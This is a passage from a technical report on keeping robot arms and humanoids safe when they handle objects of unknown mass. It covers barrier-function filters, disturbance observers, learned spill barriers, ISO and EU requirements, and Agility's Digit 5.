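But the proofs in both papers don't directly cover an unknown mass. They assume that the unknown quantity adds something to the motion and that the effect of each command is known, but a hidden load changes that effect. Taylor and Ames tested their method on a simulated car with unknown friction but a known mass.

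A change of load causes another problem because the range of possible masses can only narrow. If the arm puts down the 2 kg object and picks up a 5 kg one, it still reserves 0.16 m but needs 0.23 m. A developer could reset the range to 0–6 kg every time the gripper closes.

### Estimating an unexplained force

A disturbance observer attributes any difference between the expected and actual motion to an outside force. If the controller applies a force *u* and measures an acceleration *a*, the unexplained force is *M*₀*a* − *u*. The observer smooths this value to reduce noise:

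d*f̂*/d*t* = *ω*(*M*₀*a* − *u* − *f̂*),

where *f̂* is the estimate and *ω* sets how quickly it follows. *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2022) combines such an observer with a barrier.

When the arm carries a hidden 2 kg load, full braking slows it at 3.3 m/s² instead of 5 m/s². The observer estimates the shortfall as a forward push of 6.7 N. This leaves 13.3 N of effective braking on a 4 kg arm, which gives the correct stopping distance of 0.15 m.

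However, the robot gets this evidence only after it starts to brake. At constant horizontal speed, the hidden load produces no unexplained force. While the arm speeds up, the load acts like a force that holds it back. If the arm is accelerating under a force of 20 newtons when it suddenly has to brake, the observer's estimate is still 6.7 newtons of resistance, which gives a predicted stopping distance of only 0.075 m. With *ω* = 33 per second, the error largely disappears within 0.1 seconds, but the arm travels about 0.08 m in that time. The robot could avoid this error by working out the mass from the vertical force during the lift, before it moves sideways.

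The remaining error weakens the guarantee by a predictable amount. If the robot starts in the safe set and the estimate of d*h*/d*t* can be wrong by up to *e*, the barrier condition keeps *h* above −*e*/*α* instead of above zero. With *e* = 0.02 m/s and *α* = 2 per second, the robot may cross the safety boundary by up to 1 cm. A designer can prevent this by adding *e* to the required rate, but needs a reliable upper limit on the error. RoboAda also infers a load's effect from motion, but provides no such limit for its estimates.

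*Decentralized Geometric Control for Cable-Suspended Payload Transport with Adaptive Mass Estimation* (2026) applies a related idea to drones carrying a hanging load, and increases the safety margin when the estimated disturbance grows. *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses an observer on a simulated seven-joint arm, but the unknown disturbance is a smooth oscillation, which is easier to follow than the sudden weight of an object at pick-up.

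### A comparison on a drone

*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods with a new one. The new filter stores thousands of possible models of the robot, each with a different combination of payload, wind and drag. At every step, it scores the models by how well they predicted the last 0.1 seconds of motion. It keeps the best one and any others within a chosen tolerance, and allows only actions that satisfy the barrier condition for all of them. Older measurements drop out of the score, so the filter can adapt again when the load changes.

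In simulation, a drone with 30% hidden extra mass had to fly past ten obstacles in a wind that repeatedly reversed. Each method made 26 flights:

| Filter | No collision | No collision and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% |
| Robust to the worst wind and drag | 100% | 0% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 62% |
| Robust adaptive barrier | 88% | 88% |
| Set of models | 100% | 100% |
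| True values supplied | 100% | 100% |

The robust filter avoided every obstacle only because the drone climbed out of the course within 0.35 seconds and never returned. The test also favoured the new method, whose models included the payload's effect on how the drone responds to thrust, whereas the observer and the adaptive barrier represented every disturbance as an added force.

Every collision that occurred while using the adaptive filters or the observer followed a moment when no action satisfied the barrier conditions. The program then carried out the unfiltered command. A robot arm could face the same situation if it is already too close to an obstacle when it discovers that its load is heavy.

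The new filter's guarantee also holds only if at least one stored model predicts outcomes at least as bad as the real ones, the tolerance is wide enough to keep that model, and some action meets the safety constraint under every remaining model. The robot can't check the first two conditions during use, and AL-Sunni and colleagues chose the tolerance by experiment.

They also flew a small real drone with a weight swinging from a rope beside an obstacle. The drone crossed its safety limit with a fixed model but stayed within it with the new filter, even after the researchers cut the rope in flight. In a test of an unknown surface, a miniature racing car on slippery plastic tyres completed six laps with the new method, but crashed with a fixed model calibrated for rubber ones. The car also crashed with the fixed model on rubber tyres, so the wrong friction value can't fully explain the difference.

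### Learning a barrier for spills

All these methods need a formula or a simulator for the hazard. Neither is readily available for an open bag of sweets, which bends as the robot lifts it and spills at an angle that depends on the grasp. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) trained a barrier from camera images instead.

The method starts with a world model, a network that compresses recent images and the gripper's position into a list of numbers called the latent state *z*. The model predicts how each action will change *z*. People label recorded images as "spilled" or "not spilled", and a second network learns from these labels to compute a margin *ℓ*(*z*) that is negative after a spill and positive otherwise.

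A positive margin isn't enough for safety, because a bag can still be full when a spill has become unavoidable. The barrier therefore has to look ahead:

*V*(*z*) = min{*ℓ*(*z*), max *V*(*z*′)},

where *z*′ is the next state and the maximum is over all available actions. *V* is the lowest margin that will occur if the robot acts as safely as possible from now on. A third network learns to estimate *Q*(*z*, *a*), the same quantity for a robot that first takes action *a*. During use, the filter samples thousands of actions and picks the one closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

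*Q*(*z*, *a*) ≥ *kV*(*z*),

apart from a small allowance for error. With *k* = 0.85, the value may fall by up to 15% per step. This plays the same role as the ordinary barrier condition. Evaluating 7,600 actions takes about 10 milliseconds.

Two changes to the training made this work. The researchers penalised steep changes in *ℓ*, because a network trained only to separate spills from non-spills tends to jump from "safe" to "unsafe", which gives the filter little warning. They also trained *Q* on actions from both the policy and a cautious backup policy. When *Q* was trained without the policy's actions, it was unreliable for the actions the filter had to check, and the robot spilled sweets in 20% of trials in a preliminary lifting test.

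In the main test, a real arm had to pick up an open bag without spilling the sweets. The researchers deliberately trained its policy on both good and bad grasps. Each version made 20 attempts from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | No spill, but bag not lifted | Lifted without a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the backup policy near danger | 0% | 62% | 38% |
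| Learned barrier without the steepness penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Learned barrier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented spills, but only the full method let the robot complete more tasks. Its remaining failures all came from one starting position, where its corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations the policy had not learned to handle. With no spills in 60 attempts, the true spill rate could still be as high as 4.9% (at 95% confidence).

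The policy needed 215 demonstrations and the world model needed 735 recorded runs, all for one task. Labeling took little effort because a person only had to mark whether an image showed a spill. But collecting examples of spills is harder when the bag holds glass or hot soup.

### Objects outside the training data

A proof of safety requires the barrier condition to hold in every state the robot can reach. Training checks it only in the states that occur in the data, and only as the world model predicts them. For an unfamiliar object, the network may output a large margin because no training example corrected it. Nakamura and colleagues state that, for this reason, their method can't offer a formal guarantee.

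Knoedler and colleagues showed that a learned barrier can fail badly when conditions change. A simulated car with a barrier trained for two obstacles reached its goal safely in 100% of runs. When they changed the scene to a single obstacle and retrained the world model and the margin function, but not the barrier, the success rate fell to 11%. Their own method, which recalculates the barrier from simulated futures, went from 95% to 94%.

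A barrier that receives only images and the gripper's position also gives the same value to a full bag and a half-full bag that look alike, until the bags start to move differently.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest a partial remedy as future work, which is to estimate the network's uncertainty. A developer can train several networks on the same data and have the robot stop when their predictions disagree. This can catch a strange-looking object, but it is less likely to catch a familiar-looking carton with unusual contents, because all the networks have learned the same association between how an object looks and how it behaves.

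Conformal calibration turns past errors into a safety margin with a known failure rate. Suppose a network predicts how much clearance will remain between a drink and the rim of its mug. A developer measures the true clearance in *n* test runs, calculates how far each prediction was too high, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. To allow a failure rate of *δ*, the developer takes the error in position

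⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *δ*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and *δ* = 5%, this is the 95th error. If it is 6 mm, the robot subtracts 6 mm from every prediction. The corrected prediction will then be too high in at most 5% of new runs on average. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the developer needs at least 999 runs.

The method works with any network, but the new runs must come from the same mix of objects and conditions as the test runs. If the test mugs were half full, the 5% figure doesn't apply to full ones. Even with the right mix, the figure is an average, so a rare type of mug could spill much more often. The developer also has to collect the test runs with the filter switched on, because its corrections change how the robot moves.

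### Generalist policies with unknown loads

No filter described so far gives a generalist VLA a guarantee that covers an unknown load. AEGIS, VLPSA and the filter used by Huang and colleagues protect VLAs from collisions, but none models the held object's mass. Knoedler and colleagues and AL-Sunni and colleagues allowed for unknown mass, but their robots followed conventional controllers or a human operator. The learned barrier filtered a policy that could pick up only one kind of bag. Cao and colleagues' energy limit doesn't require knowing the object's mass, but it doesn't limit how far a heavy object travels before it stops.

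Existing methods should be enough to build such a filter for stopping distance alone. A developer could take the robot's payload limit as the worst case, keep the stopping distance for that load clear around the arm and the held object, and use a gentle test lift to reject anything heavier. The VLA would need no retraining, although it would often move more slowly than necessary. The guarantee would not hold if the object slid out of the gripper during braking, and preventing that requires a minimum friction as well as a maximum mass.

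## What do standards and laws require of robots that handle unknown objects?

Robot safety standards require a maker to assess the risks of a defined use, which for an industrial arm normally includes a known load. They include no ready-made method for assessing a robot that may have to pick up anything. The first international standard for self-balancing robots is due around mid-2028, more than a year after a new EU machinery law takes effect. Until the standard is published, the easiest way to show that such a robot is safe is to limit what it may pick up.

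### From a risk assessment to a safety function

Most robot safety standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They are voluntary, but regulators and customers often rely on them. The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. The new edition states requirements that the 2011 edition only implied, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Part 1 covers the robot alone, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper.

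ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" because whether people can safely work beside a robot depends on the particular application. For example, an arm that is harmless when holding a foam block could be dangerous when holding a knife.

A risk assessment starts with the robot's intended use and any misuse the maker can reasonably foresee. The maker lists the hazards, estimates how severe and likely each one is, and reduces the risks in a fixed order. Changes to the design come first, then protective measures, and finally instructions and warnings.

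Suppose a kitchen robot has a rated payload of 3 kg. The maker could design it to carry jars close to the floor and add a function that stops the arm when someone comes near. The instruction "do not lift more than 3 kg" comes last because it works only if the user knows what each object weighs. The maker can easily foresee that someone will ask the robot to lift a full stockpot.

A safety function is a protective measure that runs in the control system, such as an emergency stop, a speed limit or a limit on contact force. Engineers keep safety functions separate from the task program, often on a dedicated controller, so that a bug in that program can't disable them.

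Performance levels from *a* to *e* rate how reliable a safety function is. At level *d*, which is common for robots, the probability of a dangerous failure is between one in 10 million and one in a million per hour, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. A fleet of 500 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would average between 0.2 and 2 such failures a year.

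This figure covers random hardware faults, not wrong assumptions. If a controller calculates a stopping distance from the wrong mass, the arm may hit someone even though the hardware worked as designed.

### Where ISO 10218 needs the load

Part 1 has a clause on payload setting, which is the load value entered in the controller, and clauses on limiting stopping time and distance. Manufacturers usually publish stopping distances for one third, two thirds and all of the rated payload. An engineer who doesn't know the load can use the full-payload figure, as long as the robot never lifts more than its rated payload.

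One way to let people share a robot's space is speed and separation monitoring, which stops the robot before a person can reach it. Leaving out margins for reach and measurement errors, the required distance is

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d*,

where *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ the system's reaction time, *t*ₛ the stopping time and *d* the stopping distance. Engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s.

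A 10 kg arm that moves at 1 m/s and brakes with 100 newtons stops in 0.10 seconds and 5 cm. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, it needs 47 cm of separation from a person walking toward it. A hidden 5 kg load raises the stopping time to 0.15 seconds and the required separation to 57.5 cm. Most of the increase is the 8 cm that the person walks in the extra 0.05 seconds.

Another method, power and force limiting, allows contact but limits its force. ISO moved most of its 2016 specification for such contact, ISO/TS 15066, into Part 2. According to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, the new text distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that only pushes it away, and sets limits on force and pressure.

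ISO/TS 15066 also gives a formula for the highest safe speed *v* when the body part is free to move away:

*v* = *F*/√(*mk*), with 1/*m* = 1/*m*ₕ + 1/(*M*/2 + *L*).

*F* is the force limit, *k* the stiffness of the body part, *m*ₕ its effective mass, *M* the mass of the robot's moving parts and *L* the load, including the gripper. For the chest, the specification uses 280 newtons, 25,000 newtons per metre and 40 kg. If the moving parts weigh 8 kg and the load 0.5 kg, the arm may move at up to 0.88 m/s. If the load is really 5 kg, a collision at that speed produces about 377 newtons, 35% over the limit.

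The same error matters much less for a hand. The extra load raises the force by only about 3%, because a hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and moves out of the way easily.

Whether a push stays within the pressure limits depends on the shape of the object. A push of 20 newtons spread over 10 cm² produces 2 newtons per cm². The same push through a sharp corner with an area of 0.05 cm² produces 400 newtons per cm², which exceeds the specification's limits for a clamped body part, which range from about 110 to 300. A camera may detect a sharp corner, but someone still has to decide in advance which corners are acceptable.

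Contact limits don't cover falling objects. The 2025 edition created a class of small robots, Class I, with moving parts up to 10 kg, forces up to 50 newtons and speeds up to 250 mm/s, according to Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric. Moving parts at the mass and speed limits have about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, compared with about 12 joules for a 1.2 kg jar that has fallen 1 m. The risk assessment therefore has to address drops separately. One possible safeguard is a gripper that stays closed when the power fails, though it doesn't help if the jar is too slippery for it to hold.

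### Standards in preparation

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) doesn't apply to consumer products or to service robots that the public can approach. It also doesn't cover the hazards of mounting an arm on a mobile base. According to a proposal to ISO, the standards for driverless trucks and service robots didn't cover self-balancing robots in factories.

That proposal led to ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including humanoids, four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. The standard will apply only in workplaces closed to the public, and a second part will address integrating the robots into applications.

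ISO 13482 covers robots in homes, shops and other non-industrial settings. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a new edition that will replace the 2014 edition and base its requirements on the conditions for physical contact with people. Two more ISO drafts are at an earlier stage. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* covers mobile robots that don't need to balance, and *Robotics — Safety requirements* covers requirements common to industrial and service robots.

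| Standard | Robots covered | Stage on ISO's page |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial arms and their installations | Published in February 2025 |
| ISO 13482, new edition | Service robots, at home or in business | Final draft awaiting approval, stage 50.00 (June 2026) |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial robots | Committee reviewing a draft, stage 30.20 (June 2026) |
| ISO 26058-1 | Other industrial mobile robots | Working draft, stage 20.60 |
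| ISO 25874 | Industrial and service robots | Working draft, stage 20.60 |

Novanta, which belongs to the working group for ISO 25785-1, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which implies publication around mid-2028. The *Robotics* project page from DIN, the German standards body, shows that European adoption is already under way.

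All of these standards except ISO 13482 and Part 1 of ISO 10218 explicitly exclude loads whose nature can create danger, such as molten metals, acids and radiating materials. A maker can't rely on a standard with this exclusion for those hazards and has to assess them separately, but the exclusion doesn't ban robots from handling such loads.

The exclusion for loads that are dangerous by nature doesn't remove ordinary objects with hidden weight, such as a heavy jar of jam, from a standard's scope. But a robot that chooses its own objects may not be able to tell which loads are excluded. For example, an opaque bottle under a workbench could hold water or acid. If the robot might pick up the bottle by mistake, the maker has to treat this as foreseeable and either prevent it or assess the consequences.

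*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) describes gaps in standards for humanoid robots, as identified by a study group at IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also publishes standards. The group concluded that most existing standards assume a robot that is fixed or stays upright without power. It proposed that the standards body ASTM develop test methods, IEEE develop performance metrics, and ISO develop safety thresholds.

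The study focuses on how to classify humanoids, how stable they are and how they interact with people. It calls stability the critical bottleneck. It doesn't treat handling unknown objects as a separate theme, although it mentions limited dexterity as a hazard. Unknown objects also affect stability, because a hidden load can make a humanoid fall. The average humanoid in the study's data is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg.

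### China's humanoid standards

China has moved faster. In 2026, its market regulator approved six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general rules, environmental perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation, and platforms for testing in simulation, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

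The perception standard is the most relevant to objects with hidden properties. Its drafters included Daimon Robotics, which makes camera-based touch sensors, and they drew on experience with touch sensing and data from physical interaction. Gasgoo explains that a robot doing delicate work has to detect where it touches an object, how the force changes and whether the object is slipping. But the standard is a recommendation, and its stated purpose is to make products easier to compare. Gasgoo mentions no required test of payload, grasping or touch in any of the six standards. If one exists, it is most likely in the standard on task operation.

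A larger programme may fill this gap. In August 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft plan to have 100 or more important humanoid standards in place by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The plan includes methods for testing and grading what humanoids can do, requirements for industrial use, and safety governance. It also proposes a unique identifier for each robot, which could help investigators match an accident to the right machine and software.

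A capability grade wouldn't necessarily measure safety. A robot could earn a high grade for lifting an object known to weigh 20 kg and still drop a 5 kg box that looks empty.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and, unlike an ISO standard, is binding. It sets general safety goals. If the EU recognises a standard for a type of machine, a maker that follows the standard can presume the machine meets the goals the standard covers. Otherwise, the maker has to show through its own analysis and tests that the machine meets them.

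Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a September guide that reviewed five ISO texts on humanoids and legged robots and found that ISO had published none of them. It also stresses that the applicable rules depend on the use, so the same humanoid may have to meet one set of standards on a production line and another as a service robot.

The regulation also covers machines that learn. Under Annex III, which contains the safety goals, a risk assessment must include hazards from behaviour that the machine is intended to develop after sale. The control system of a machine with such "self-evolving" behaviour must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at any time. The machine must also record data on safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep this data for a year.

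The phrase "defined task" is difficult to apply to a general-purpose robot, because a task such as "help around the house" sets almost no limits that an assessor could check, unlike "carry closed plastic boxes of up to 10 kg".

Makers may assess the conformity of most machines themselves, but Annex I requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. This requirement clearly covers a detector that keeps learning to recognise people while in use. It's less clear whether it covers a detector whose weights stay fixed after training.

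The requirement depends on whether the network performs a safety function. A vision-language-action model (VLA) that only proposes movements does not, but a history encoder that estimates a load does if the robot uses the estimate to decide how close it may come to a person.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. Le Fil Robotique points out that the postponement doesn't delay the Machinery Regulation.

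The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component broadly, as any component whose failure endangers people or property, even if it has no protective purpose. A vision-language-action (VLA) model that controls a robot carrying hot pans could therefore qualify. However, the high-risk duties apply only if the product also needs an outside assessment.

The United States relies more on general duties. OSHA enforces the "General Duty Clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The humanoid maker Agility Robotics says that it designs its robots to meet well-known standards to satisfy this clause, and that a recent audit included on-site checks for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards. The clause protects workers, so it doesn't cover a family using a robot at home. US and Canadian bodies began work in 2025 on adopting the new ISO 10218 as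 national standards, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

Conventional safety engineering relies on reviewing a program's logic and calculating how often the hardware will fail. Neither method shows whether a neural network will recognise a person crouching behind a box. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that addresses this problem, distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that is isolated well enough that it can't interfere with one.

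A technical report gives guidance but no requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a further document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes two principles the company wants TS 22440 to address: makers should measure how often the AI fails and why, and keep monitoring it after deployment to catch new conditions and declining performance.

Monitoring matters especially for unknown objects, because no test before sale can include all of them. A maker could record every slip and every unexpectedly heavy lift, then lower the payload limit or exclude a type of object if these happen too often. But monitoring detects a problem only after it has occurred, so it can't replace setting a limit for the worst case at the start.

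### Agility's Digit 5

Digit, a two-legged humanoid from the US company Agility, shows how a maker can separate safety functions from the software that runs the robot's tasks. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell if it lost communication with it. Agility next built a dedicated safety computer into the robot, which intervenes if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, its safety functions meet performance level *d*.

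Agility also changed how Digit stops. The robot now performs a category 1 stop, which brings it to a controlled halt before cutting power to the motors. An immediate power cut would make a standing humanoid collapse. Even with these measures, Agility kept every Digit in the field behind physical barriers.

Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) introduced the company's next model on 15 September. "Cooperatively safe" means that the robot can share a space with people at a safe distance without barriers, not that it can safely touch them. Digit 5 can stop or sit down when someone comes near, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). It also uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves.

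An NVIDIA computer runs the function that detects people. It is part of NVIDIA's Halos safety platform. NVIDIA says the platform's operating system supplies certified software components between the hardware and the robot's application. Agility also takes part in an NVIDIA inspection programme that checks software and computing systems against standards such as ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469, according to Humanoid Guide's *NVIDIA Halos safety platform adds Agility Digit as first adopter*. Certified components make a robot easier to certify, but they don't establish that the whole robot is safe with a particular load.

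A second company, FORT Robotics, supplies protection from outside the robot, including a pendant that lets a supervisor stop the robot immediately and systems that help it detect people beyond the range of its own sensors (Koetsier, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, 2026). Digit 5 should ship in 2027. *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that it was still in development in November 2026.

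These measures mainly concern where people are, when the robot should stop and how it stops. Agility's account of its safety design doesn't describe how Digit 5 checks an object's weight or what happens if a load is heavier than expected. These details matter more with this model because it can carry 50 pounds (23 kg), up from about 35 pounds (16 kg). It also has interchangeable grippers, including a paddle, a claw and a five-fingered hand, so the friction and the safe grip force may change with the gripper.

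A hidden load could also affect the protective stop. If a 66 kg humanoid holds 23 kg at 40 cm in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 10 cm. If the robot doesn't account for that shift when it sits down, the stop could tip it over. A maker could test this by triggering the stop while the robot holds the heaviest permitted load in the least favourable position.

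### Showing that a robot is safe with unknown objects

Testing alone can't practically show that a learned policy is as reliable as a safety function. To establish with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a maker needs about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours in total, about 2% of that. A new version of the policy could also invalidate the evidence. Makers therefore need another argument, and they have three main options.

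Restricting which objects a robot may handle fits existing standards best. At a GXO warehouse in Georgia, the robot Digit takes plastic totes from mobile robots and places them on conveyors. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that it has moved more than 100,000 totes, but this figure doesn't show how many it dropped. The totes' shape and surface are known, and the warehouse can set a maximum weight. The maker can then test the heaviest and most unevenly loaded tote instead of every possible object.

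A restriction on which objects a robot may handle has to be enforceable. In a warehouse, people and machines control what reaches the robot. In a home, the robot would have to recognise which objects it may touch, and that recognition would become part of the safety case. A developer couldn't use Gemini Robotics ER 2 to recognise them, because its model card forbids safety-critical use.

**Weighing before lifting** allows more variety. The robot can reject an overweight box before touching it, using a scale under the pick-up point, or during a gentle test lift, using a force sensor. If the robot's stopping distance depends on the weight limit, the measurement must be as reliable as the safety function it supports. The nudge test for boxes falls far short of this, as it gave the right answer for only 15 of 20 new boxes on a real robot.

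An arm that can lift a heavy object close to the body may fail when it reaches out, so limiting the motors' strength is not an adequate substitute for weighing the object. Weighing, however, does not measure friction or fragility.

**A certified safety layer** around a vision-language-action (VLA) policy lets the maker use the policy without certifying it. The layer monitors speed, distance and force, and stops the robot when any of these reaches its limit. Digit's onboard safety computer works this way. If the layer doesn't depend on how the policy behaves, the maker can update the policy without repeating the whole assessment.

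The safety filters that researchers have tested on VLAs aren't ready to serve as a certifiable safety layer. With AEGIS, one such filter, 31% of simulated runs still included a collision. A certifiable layer would probably have to use simpler rules, such as stopping whenever a person enters a fixed zone, with the zone sized for the heaviest permitted load. It would also need a safe way to stop while holding something, because a sudden halt can shake an object out of the gripper.

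| Approach | What the maker has to prove | Hazards that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the objects | Nothing else can reach the gripper, and the worst permitted object is safe | Damage or changed contents in a permitted object |
| Weigh before lifting | The measurement is reliable and the test lift is harmless | Slipping, crushing, spilling, later changes in weight |
| Certified layer | The layer detects danger in time and the robot can stop safely with any permitted load | Anything the layer doesn't measure, such as a cracking glass |

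A warehouse can combine all three by allowing only one type of tote, weighing each one on the conveyor and having a safety controller assume the maximum weight. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about friction and shifting contents, and the maker can reduce it with totes that have handles and dividers.

Makers have fewer ways to control which objects a robot handles in a home, so they might begin with objects that do little harm if dropped. A robot that carries up to 2 kg of dry laundry needs a weight limit and a way to keep hard objects out of the basket. A robot that empties a dishwasher handles wet glasses and sharp knives, so its maker would also have to show that the gripper can hold each item without breaking it. Neither a weight measurement nor a collision-avoidance layer can establish that.
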